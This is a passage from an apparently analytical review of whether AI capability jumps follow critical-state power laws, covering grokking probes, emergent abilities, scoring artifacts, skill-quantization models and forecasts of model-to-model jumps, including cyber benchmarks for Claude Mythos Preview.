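Even in the probe, an avalanche can be large without spreading. A parameter at twice the threshold takes two sweeps to fall below it, even if it affects no neighbour, and one at ten times the threshold takes seven. If a few gradients become very large compared with the rest, the count rises even when no parameter sets off another.

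The rule also forces D toward 1. Because the threshold is the 90th percentile, a tenth of the parameters are active in the first sweep, so the count is at least about 0.1N. With at most 20 sweeps, it can't exceed 20N. Over a wide enough range of N, a count within these bounds must grow in proportion to N, so D can't stay above or below 1 as networks grow.

The upper limit doesn't explain the measured values. XOR avalanches usually ended within ten sweeps, and at D = 1.2 the number of parameters could in principle grow about 300-billion-fold before the activation count went from the lower limit to the upper one. But the limits do show that when D differs from 1, the number of activations per parameter changes with network size. In modular addition, a D of 1.12 implies that the largest network has about 41% more activations per parameter than the smallest, and a D of 0.92 implies about 20%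 fewer. These moderate trends over a 17-fold range of sizes are weak evidence for two distinct phases.

Wang's evidence from finite-size scaling has the same problem. The cutoff in avalanche size grows as N^1.02, and the rescaled distributions roughly match. But the probe's limits would make the cutoff grow roughly in proportion to N even without a critical state. They also confine avalanche sizes in a given network to a 200-fold range, which is narrow for testing whether a distribution has a heavy tail.

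Wang acknowledges that random gradients give a D of about 1, and therefore relies on D crossing 1 at grokking, not on the value. This is a good reply to the claim that the result is purely an artifact, but it doesn't show that D = 1 is critical, since the reference point comes from gradients with no structure.

D also crosses 1 in opposite directions in the two tasks. Wang sees this as evidence against a coincidence specific to one task, and suggests that D = 1 attracts networks from both sides. But the networks do not stay there: D ends at 1.20 in one task and 0.92 in the other. Wang's other term for D = 1, a "separatrix" or boundary between two regimes, fits the data better. Test 5 requires a system to return to the critical state after a disturbance, so a system that crosses a boundary and keeps going does not pass.

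XOR is a doubtful example of grokking. Wang trains the network on all four possible inputs and tests it on the same four, so there are no unseen inputs to generalize to. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* describes this as "a methodological feature, not a limitation", because it isolates the change in the gradients from differences between training and test data. The setup does isolate abrupt learning, but it leaves modular addition as the only task that supports the claim about generalization.

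The choice of system size is also open to question. Bi and colleagues argue that changing a network's width or parameter count produces a different kind of model instead of a larger version of the same system, so they varied the modulus.

### The same probe on language models

Searches found no independent replication. The closest study is a follow-up by Wang and Du (2026), *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, which applied the probe to two families of published language models, with up to 500 sweeps instead of 20. For Pico-LM, with four sizes from 11 million to 570 million parameters, they used saved gradients from part of each network. For Pythia, with five sizes from 14 million to 410 million, they used the change in the weights between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

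Wang and Du found that D was 0.988 ± 0.015 in Pico-LM and 0.996 ± 0.009 in Pythia for most of the period they analysed. They found no sharp crossing, and D did not correlate significantly with how performance varied with model size. The counting rule alone would produce a value this close to 1 in large networks, although Wang and Du suspect that opposing effects partly cancel in Pythia.

Other quantities from the probe did track performance, including the number of activations per parameter per sweep. In a control that the April papers don't report, Wang and Du randomly shuffled the gradient values among the parameters, which keeps their sizes but destroys any pattern in where they occur. Shuffling hardly changed how avalanche duration grew with model size for Pico-LM. For Pythia, about three quarters of the difference from random gradients remained. The probe's durations therefore depend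 mainly on the sizes of the gradients, and much less on which parameters have them. Repeating the modular addition experiment with shuffled gradients would show whether the same is true of D at grokking.

Wang and Du also draw more cautious conclusions than those in the April papers. They do not claim that language model training is self-organized critical, or that a D near 1 is enough to establish criticality.

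### The claimed warning

Wang reports that, 100 to 200 epochs in advance, D separates networks that will grok from those that won't. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 for networks that later grokked and 1.75 for those that didn't. The gap is large, but using it as a forecast has three problems.

D is a slope fitted across networks of different sizes, so it can't be computed from a single run. A developer would have to train a family of networks to measure D, and the result would apply to the family as a whole.

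The crossing at D = 1 also appears only after Wang aligns the runs by the epoch at which each one grokked, which nobody knows until it has happened. Halfway to grokking could mean epoch 15 for one network and epoch 1,500 for another. In ordinary training time, Wang finds no clear crossing. The comparison at epoch 100 does use ordinary time, but grokking came anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000 across the widths Wang tried, so some networks could have grokked already while others still had thousands of epochs to go.

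Finally, the first group contains networks of six chosen widths, while the second contains every run that failed to grok, at any available width. Since D describes how avalanches vary with network size, a different mix of sizes could change it even if grokking had no effect. Wang calls the second group a broad negative control. A fairer test would compare successful and failed runs of the same widths, set a threshold in advance, and count the false alarms in new runs.

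### Other early warnings

Several other signals change before grokking, and most need only one training run. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) uses oscillations in the training loss during early epochs to predict whether a network will grok, though not when. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) switches off random units and finds that test accuracy starts to vary more from trial to trial before grokking. *ILDR* (2026) finds that the size of the weights typically changes at or after the transition, which makes it a less useful signal.

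Most of these signals have not been properly tested as forecasts. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) at least specifies a rule for raising an alarm: a geometric measure must exceed both ten times its starting level and a set minimum. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests its alarm on new runs and reports both false alarms and lead time, which depends on the threshold. Its test set has only 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, so a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points.

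The most thorough test, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), used 466 grokking runs. Each method could raise one alarm per run, and could raise alarms in at most 5% of the runs where the ability never appeared. For networks that recognize handwritten digits, a combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. That warning collapsed when Howe changed the training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked progress. A simpler probe of the network's internal content still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning but was more prone to false alarms.

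On modular arithmetic, the kind of task in Wang's second paper, no method met the 5% limit. Some networks that had learned the wrong structure and would never generalize showed more apparent progress than networks about to grok. Howe also abandoned a measure that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, because it failed on new runs and had largely been detecting Howe's own changes to the training. A gap in D between two groups of runs could mislead in a similar way.

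Howe had more success with small language models, using the known mechanism behind induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Induction depends on a component that forms earlier and attends to the previous token. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The time at which the earlier component formed predicted the order in which the runs gained induction almost perfectly, with a median warning of 975 steps. Howe then kept the prediction rule unchanged, including its 300-step window, and tested it on two new set-ups. It was right in 10 of 10 runs on the first and 9 of 10 on the second.

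Using even this signal required some understanding of the task. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction could not develop. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed the false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. The method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know, and Howe has tested its timing forecasts only on small models.

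## Emergent abilities as models are scaled up

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extending a trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This original sense of emergence compares finished models of different sizes, whereas Howe forecast abilities that appear during a single training run.

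Three-digit addition is a well-known example of an emergent ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while a model with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Another example is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of this, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and the same general design, so greater scale was enough.

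The size at which an ability appears can vary with the type of model. Wei and colleagues describe a method of training models to follow instructions. It worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different type. The sizes that researchers compared are also far apart. The addition example has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the rise was abrupt or steep but continuous.

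### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, then

accuracy = p^L

For a ten-token answer, this turns a gradual improvement into a steep rise:

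| Accuracy per token | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers entirely correct | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The number of wrong tokens roughly halves from each column to the next, with no sudden change. The weakest model would probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem to lack the ability.

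Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abrupt jumps depend on how performance is scored, using two arithmetic tasks and the GPT-3 family. When they measured how far the digits were from the right ones instead of counting perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two measures accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. For the LaMDA family of models, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives the right option.

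### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores were flat, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But they pointed out that a lack of partial credit can't explain why the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning suddenly become better than chance.

A smooth measure can also mislead. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit off by one, so a digit-by-digit measure scores them equally, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. Progress on such a measure may have little to do with learning to add.

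Other jumps remain under the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss on ordinary text instead of their size. On two multiple-choice exams, performance improved markedly only once this loss fell below a threshold. The threshold appeared in accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, so the scoring rule didn't create it. Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without enough layers.

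The most detailed evidence comes from following single abilities through training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model reads the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and should continue with 9. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because probability is a continuous measure.

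The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens influence each prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components, called heads, from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it. This produced most of the improvement, and copying more heads produced more of it. But the abilities they tested are elementary, and the models were far smaller than current leading ones.

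### Differences between random starts

Baherwani and colleagues compared ten versions of each Pythia model, which differed in their random starting weights. At the smaller sizes, some versions learned the repetition task and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

This kind of luck can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% across four increasing model sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size won't see those averages, and has a 23% chance of getting scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, which would look like an emergent ability.

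Zhao, Qin and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained on addition (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025). They trained 200 models at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The split first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another, but the successful group became a majority only at larger sizes.

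Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two trained Qwen2.5 models, randomized their last attention layer and output layer, and retrained 80 copies of each on news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% (the score for guessing) or above. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25% or more. Much of this jump came from learning to answer in the required format, which the group near 0% had not done.

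A critical state should produce partial successes of many sizes. Two distinct outcomes, separated by a typical distance, look more like a first-order transition.

### Many independent skills

Abilities can jump even though a model's average loss falls smoothly as it grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this by supposing that knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that depend on quantum number k is

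p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss on the predictions that depend on it from b to a. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

L_n ≈ a + [(b − a)/(α ζ(α+1))] × n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the part of the loss above a falls as N^−α. The curve looks smooth because it is the sum of many small jumps.

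Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask is to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The average loss of networks trained on this data fell roughly as a power law, although the networks learned individual subtasks abruptly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The Pythia models' loss implies an α of 0.083, so the k-th most used quantum should be used in proportion to k^−1.083. Michaud and colleagues tested this by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouping them by the similarity of their gradients, treating each group as a quantum. The size of the k-th largest group fell roughly as k^−1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. This is consistent with the predicted exponent, but also with many others. The loss on most tokens also fell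 at several model sizes instead of one, so either most predictions depend on many quanta or skills are not indivisible.

The formula for p_k also determines how large the jumps are, although Michaud and colleagues do not derive this. Learning quantum k lowers the average loss by (b − a)p_k. Once a model has n quanta, the share of its jumps that are larger than s is

(s/s_min)^−1/(α+1)

where s_min is the latest and smallest jump. This matches the exceedance formula for a power law with

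τ = 1 + 1/(α+1)

For α = 0.083, τ is about 1.92. If α were 1, τ would be exactly 1.5, the standard exponent for avalanches, even though no quantum in this model triggers another. The heavy tail comes entirely from how often each skill is useful, so the model is another source of power laws that doesn't need a critical state.

The quantization model also has very different consequences for a forecaster, because its largest jumps come first and each one is smaller than all those before it, whereas the next avalanche in a sandpile could be the largest yet. With α = 0.083, the 1,001st jump is about 1,800 times smaller than the first. If this model is right, a heavy-tailed record is no reason to expect a large jump in the average loss soon. However, a skill that rarely helps to predict text, and so barely changes the average loss, could still be dangerous.

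In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) uses percolation theory to try to explain why quanta would follow a power law. Percolation theory describes how random links join points into clusters. With few links, all the clusters are small, and above a threshold, one cluster spans the whole system. At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law, with an exponent of 2.5 in high dimensions. Brill treats each cluster of data as a quantum and derives α = 1.

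This derivation seems to contain an error. It ranks a cluster by the share of data points in larger clusters, when the rank should be the number of larger clusters. With the correct rank, cluster size falls as k^−2/3, which is too slow for the quantization model, where α must be positive. Even without the error, the critical state would be a property of the data, and training would not have self-organized into a critical state.

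### Skills that depend on one another

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that treating quanta as independent may be unrealistic, since some skills probably build on others. Lubana and colleagues studied such a case by training transformers on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. An entity can have only properties of its own class, so a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The training data contain only some of the valid entity-property pairs, and the model has to infer the rest.

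Lubana and colleagues draw a link between an entity and a property whenever the pair appears in training. If a man and a lawyer share one property, the lawyer can probably have the man's other properties too. More generally, chains of links join entities and properties into clusters, and the model can infer that any entity in a cluster can have any property in it. With E entities and K properties, a cluster that spans much of the class forms after roughly √(EK) random links. For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

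Near this threshold, a single link can have a huge effect. Take two separate clusters, each with 20 entities and 400 properties. One link between them lets the 20 entities on each side take on the 400 properties of the other, which makes 16,000 more pairs available at once. The same link inside either cluster would add none. As with a grain on a sandpile, the effect depends on what is already there. (The calculation assumes that the model can follow chains of any length, which a real one may not.)

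More training reveals more pairs, so the theory predicts that the transition comes after a number of steps proportional to √K, where K is the number of descriptive properties. The experiments matched this prediction for the model's ability to match entities with descriptive properties. At the transition, its performance began to climb faster but did not jump. The number of steps before the model could put scrambled descriptive sentences in order grew as K^1.5 instead, which Lubana and colleagues cannot explain. Quadrupling the number of properties therefore doubled the wait for the first ability and made the wait for the second about eight times as long.

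This is a better candidate for avalanches than anything in the quantization model, but it isn't self-organized, because training keeps adding links, so the graph passes its critical point once and nothing brings it back. Lubana and colleagues also measured when the transition happened, but not how many pairs became available at each step.

Skills can even appear in quick succession without depending on each other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task began to improve rapidly only when the network had finished learning the common one, and it took about twice as long to learn in total, rather than ten times as long. In a simplified version of the optimizer Adam, the common task's gradient determines the direction of nearly every parameter's step until the network has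 learned that task, and then the rarer task's gradient does. The paper calls this the Domino effect, although learning the common task first only delayed the rarer one and did not help the network learn it.

### Measurements that would separate the two pictures

Independent skills and a critical network of dependent skills could produce equally good power laws, but they differ in other ways:

| Measurement | Independent skills | Dependent skills near a critical state |
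|---|---|---|
| When the largest jumps come | At the start | At any time while the system stays critical |
| The largest jump in a bigger system | Stays the same | Grows |
| Giving the model one skill artificially | No other skill follows | Others often follow |
| Removing the training data for one skill | Others arrive on time or earlier | Some arrive late or never |

The second row is a form of finite-size scaling. In the quantization model, a larger network learns more rare skills, which adds small jumps to the record and leaves the largest jump unchanged.

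Removing the training data for the first skill is the best way to detect a false cascade like the one in *Physics of Skill Learning*. The model should then learn the second skill sooner if the two merely compete, or later if the second depends on the first.

Researchers could measure the branching ratio directly by artificially adding a skill. They could copy in the attention patterns for one ability, as Baherwani and colleagues did, then continue training and count how many other abilities appear earlier than in an untouched copy. An average near 0 would favour independent skills, and an average near 1 would be evidence of a critical state. Abilities that appear immediately should not count, because they may use the same attention heads as the copied one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous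 measures, including word length and vocabulary. This suggests that the models really did reorganize, but it is only weak evidence of a cascade, because one underlying change could have affected all the measures.

### Whether anyone has measured the sizes

Searches found no fitted distribution of the sizes of emergent jumps. The closest measure is BIG-Bench's emergence score, which Schaeffer and colleagues use. It divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. A high score means that most of the improvement came in a few steps. The score does not give the size of a jump, and it depends on which model sizes the developers trained. Wei and colleagues list about two dozen abilities with the scale at which each appeared, but not the size of each jump.

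Fitting a power law to jumps in accuracy would make little sense, because accuracy can't rise by more than 100 percentage points and an all-or-nothing score exaggerates some improvements and hides others. It would be better to count the separate abilities that appear together. The Pythia models would be a good start, since each run has 154 public checkpoints and there are ten runs at each of five sizes. A researcher could test thousands of simple predictions at every checkpoint and count how many the model newly gets right. But most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is too far to show whether abilities that appear together were part of one cascade.

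### Predicting when an ability will appear

Researchers usually predict a larger model's performance by extending a trend from smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Realistic changes to the data or the experimental setup could also alter the trend.

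A loss threshold may help with forecasting, because loss is fairly predictable. If an ability appears at a known loss, a developer can estimate when the next model will reach that loss. But finding the threshold usually requires a model that already has the ability.

Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting two quantities, the chance that a run succeeds and the performance of successful runs. In their addition experiments, both mostly improved gradually as models grew, even where the most common result jumped. But estimating them takes many runs. If 10% of runs succeed, a developer who trains five models has a 59% chance of seeing no success.

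Forecasts for a particular run can be much more precise. In Howe's experiment on induction, a forecast based only on the settings would have given all 30 runs the same date for the jump. The order predicted by Howe's precursor had a correlation of 0.977 with the actual order (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 would be a perfect match. The median warning time was about 15% of the length of the training run.

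In principle, the quantization model could predict when models will learn an ability that none has yet. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. If learning time is inversely proportional to that frequency, as they assume for training that uses each example once, a skill that is useful half as often takes twice as long to learn. They do not test such forecasts on language models, and frequency alone is unlikely to be enough to make them accurate. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depends on three neighbours in the previous row. The models learned rows of up to 256 cells but made no progress in 10,000 steps on rows of 512. The update rule was equally simple in both cases, and when the researchers biased the models' attention toward the right cells, the models learned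 the longer rows almost immediately.

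## The sizes of jumps between successive AI models

Most forecasts of AI progress rely on the record of released models, in which each improvement over the previous best could count as a jump. If the whole field behaved like a sandpile, the sizes of these jumps should follow a power law with a cutoff. The commentator Matt Runchey proposed a way to check this in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* (2026). The essay describes what the data would have to look like but reports no measurements of its own.

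### Runchey's test

Runchey thinks forecasters should find out how jump sizes are distributed before they fit a curve to the trend. If jumps cluster around a typical size, extending a curve makes sense. If they follow a power law, a few large jumps, each unpredictable, would account for most of the progress, and the curve would miss them. If they follow another heavy-tailed distribution, such as a log-normal, some process other than self-organized criticality probably produces them.

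If jump sizes follow a power law, large jumps dominate the total only when the tail exponent τ is low enough. When τ is above 3, the total of many jumps grows fairly steadily, and researchers can still forecast it by fitting a curve.

The essay's four requirements for the data are more useful:

1. There should be at least a few hundred jumps.
2. Their sizes should span at least two or three orders of magnitude.
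3. Whatever drives them should be roughly uniform, like identical grains of sand.
4. The measure of size should mean the same thing for small jumps as for large ones.

Record scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, provide thousands of jumps and probably a wide enough range of sizes. But a model can gain 20 points on a new benchmark where the best score is 30%, and at most 5 points on an old one where it is 95%. The size of a jump therefore depends heavily on the age of the test, and competition also differs between new and old tests. Runchey considers several corrections and finds that each adds an assumption or shrinks the sample. Records also cover only abilities that somebody thought to test.

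Another option is to record the largest gain during each doubling of training computation. Computation is a more natural counterpart to a grain of sand, but it has doubled only 25 to 30 times since about 2010, and the dominant model designs changed in that time. Limiting the record to the transformer era would make the grains more alike but leave perhaps 15 to 30 major training runs. Recording only the largest gains would also exclude most small jumps.

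New abilities that the public noticed, such as those that arrived with ChatGPT, are closest to what people mean by a capability jump. But there are about a dozen of them, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much each one changed the world. It is also unclear what would correspond to the sandpile's grains, since research, engineering and investment all contributed.

Companies' release schedules distort the jump sizes in all three records. A company that improves its model steadily would produce one large jump a year if it released annually, but twelve small ones if it released monthly.

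### How the scale changes the distribution

Ability has no natural unit, so the requirement for a stable measure of size is the hardest to meet. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. As Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) explain in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, METR assumes that

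log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

where h is the model's time horizon, t is the length of the task and β is a slope. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If β is 1, a model's odds on a one-hour task equal its time horizon in hours.

Suppose three successive models succeed on 50%, 90% and 99% of one-hour tasks. Their odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, are 1, 9 and 99. METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a jump in time horizon can be converted into the number of years the trend would take to produce it.

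| Scale | Jump from 50% to 90% | Jump from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 9 |
| Log-odds | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Time horizon, in hours | 8 | 90 |
| Years of trend | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The first jump is more than four times as large as the second in percentage points, but the second is about 11 times as large as the first in hours. The two are nearly equal when measured in log-odds or in years of trend.

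The choice of scale can even create a power law. Suppose the jumps in ln h follow an exponential distribution with mean m, which has no heavy tail. The chance that a jump multiplies the time horizon by more than a factor f is then

P(F > f) = f^(−1/m)

Jump sizes measured as multiples of task length follow a power law with τ = 1 + 1/m. If m is 0.5, a jump of average size lengthens the time horizon by about 65%, and τ is 3. The distribution of the same jumps is not heavy-tailed when they are measured in log-odds.

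Steady progress can look heavy-tailed too. If the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles with every model, the first ten jumps are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 hours, and the last is larger than the other nine combined. Similarly, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. In minutes, that increase exceeds all earlier progress, but it is only about 1.3 doublings.

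Counting separate abilities gained or problems solved would avoid this problem, as counting topplings does in a sandpile.

### Acceleration in recent models

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines four measures of AI progress for changes in pace. The measures are a general index of benchmark results, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The team fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

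Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

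This is only one jump, so it can't show how jump sizes are distributed. Even the jump is uncertain, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well. An index that combines old and new tests also relies on an assumption about how scores on each test rise with ability, and that assumption could produce a bend if the tests changed when the models did. If the jump was real, what followed doesn't look much like a sandpile, because progress sped up, whereas a very large avalanche tends, if anything, to leave the pile quieter for a while. The faster progress looks more like the result of a new method that made further improvements possible. Epoch AI also cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and laboratories have trained their models intensively.

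*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, found little sign of sudden surges. The researchers took 6,648 job tasks from a US government list and wrote 12,078 specific examples of them. Five of 41 language models attempted each example, and people with experience of the job gave the responses more than 60,000 ratings. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

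Researchers at MIT FutureTech contrast "crashing waves", in which models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which performance improves gradually on many tasks at once. To tell the two patterns apart, they measured how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, for example from 60% to about 53%. Newer models did better than older ones by roughly the same amount at every length.

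The slope determines how suddenly a task of a given length becomes feasible. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task on which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.27, each doubling raises the log-odds of success at any given length by about 0.08. Going from 10% to 90% success requires a rise of 4.4, which would take 54 doublings, or about 12 years. If the slope were ten times as steep, the same rise would take about 15 months. METR's software and research tasks show a much steeper slope, so success may rise gradually in some kinds of work and abruptly in others.

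However, as in the quantization model, a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in single tasks if they happen at different times. The team also used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which a language model was likely to save time. This would tend to exclude work that such models couldn't do at all, where the most abrupt gains might appear. The study is good evidence against sudden surges across large groups of jobs up to late 2025, but weaker evidence against jumps in particular abilities.

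### Years ahead of trend

The research project AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, which gained a little over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007. The project's *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reviewed 37 trends, including some in much older technologies, and found ten events clearly more than a century ahead of the earlier trend and five clearly 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of a best-guess trend, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to be remarkable.

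AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which were equal to at least a century. Some events count more than once because they affected several measures. If the jump sizes followed a power law starting at ten years, its exponent τ would be about 1.35, which implies an extremely heavy tail.

That figure isn't a usable estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts mostly investigated cases that already looked discontinuous. The unit also exaggerates jumps in slow-moving fields, because the number of years is the improvement divided by the earlier rate of progress, and a rate near zero makes it enormous. For example, conventional explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful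 as TNT. The unit can also produce a power law when all the improvements are identical. Suppose every invention brings an improvement of one unit, and earlier rates are spread evenly between zero and one unit per year. The chance that an invention is more than s years ahead is then 1/s, so the jump sizes follow a power law with τ = 2.

The result also depends on which curve represents the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. Grace notes that a hyperbola, which rises ever faster as it approaches a fixed date, fits the earlier ships better. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

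The record of AI models also fits more than one trend curve. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art. The curve matched the data closely and put the fastest growth in June 2025, with slower progress afterward. Later models have far exceeded the level at which that curve flattens, but with only those 15 points, a jump ahead of one curve could have been on schedule for another.

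### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. Across these benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

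Seven months is tiny by the standard AI Impacts uses. But the underlying trend is very fast, and Rob Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that progress along a straight line on a graph can still bring a huge jump in practical impact.

The size of this jump depended partly on what Anthropic chose to release. An earlier internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. If Anthropic had released that version first, the record would contain two smaller jumps.

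The size of a jump also depends on the ability being measured. The evidence for a jump is much less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so organizations were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Results differ even between closely related tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

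The comparison group matters as well. *Claude Mythos #3* recounts an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke the trend in general ability for Anthropic's own models but not for all laboratories together. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and moved narrowly ahead, so a jump for one company was ordinary progress for the field. (Ryan Greenblatt disputes whether that analysis is meaningful.)

### A burst of solved mathematical problems

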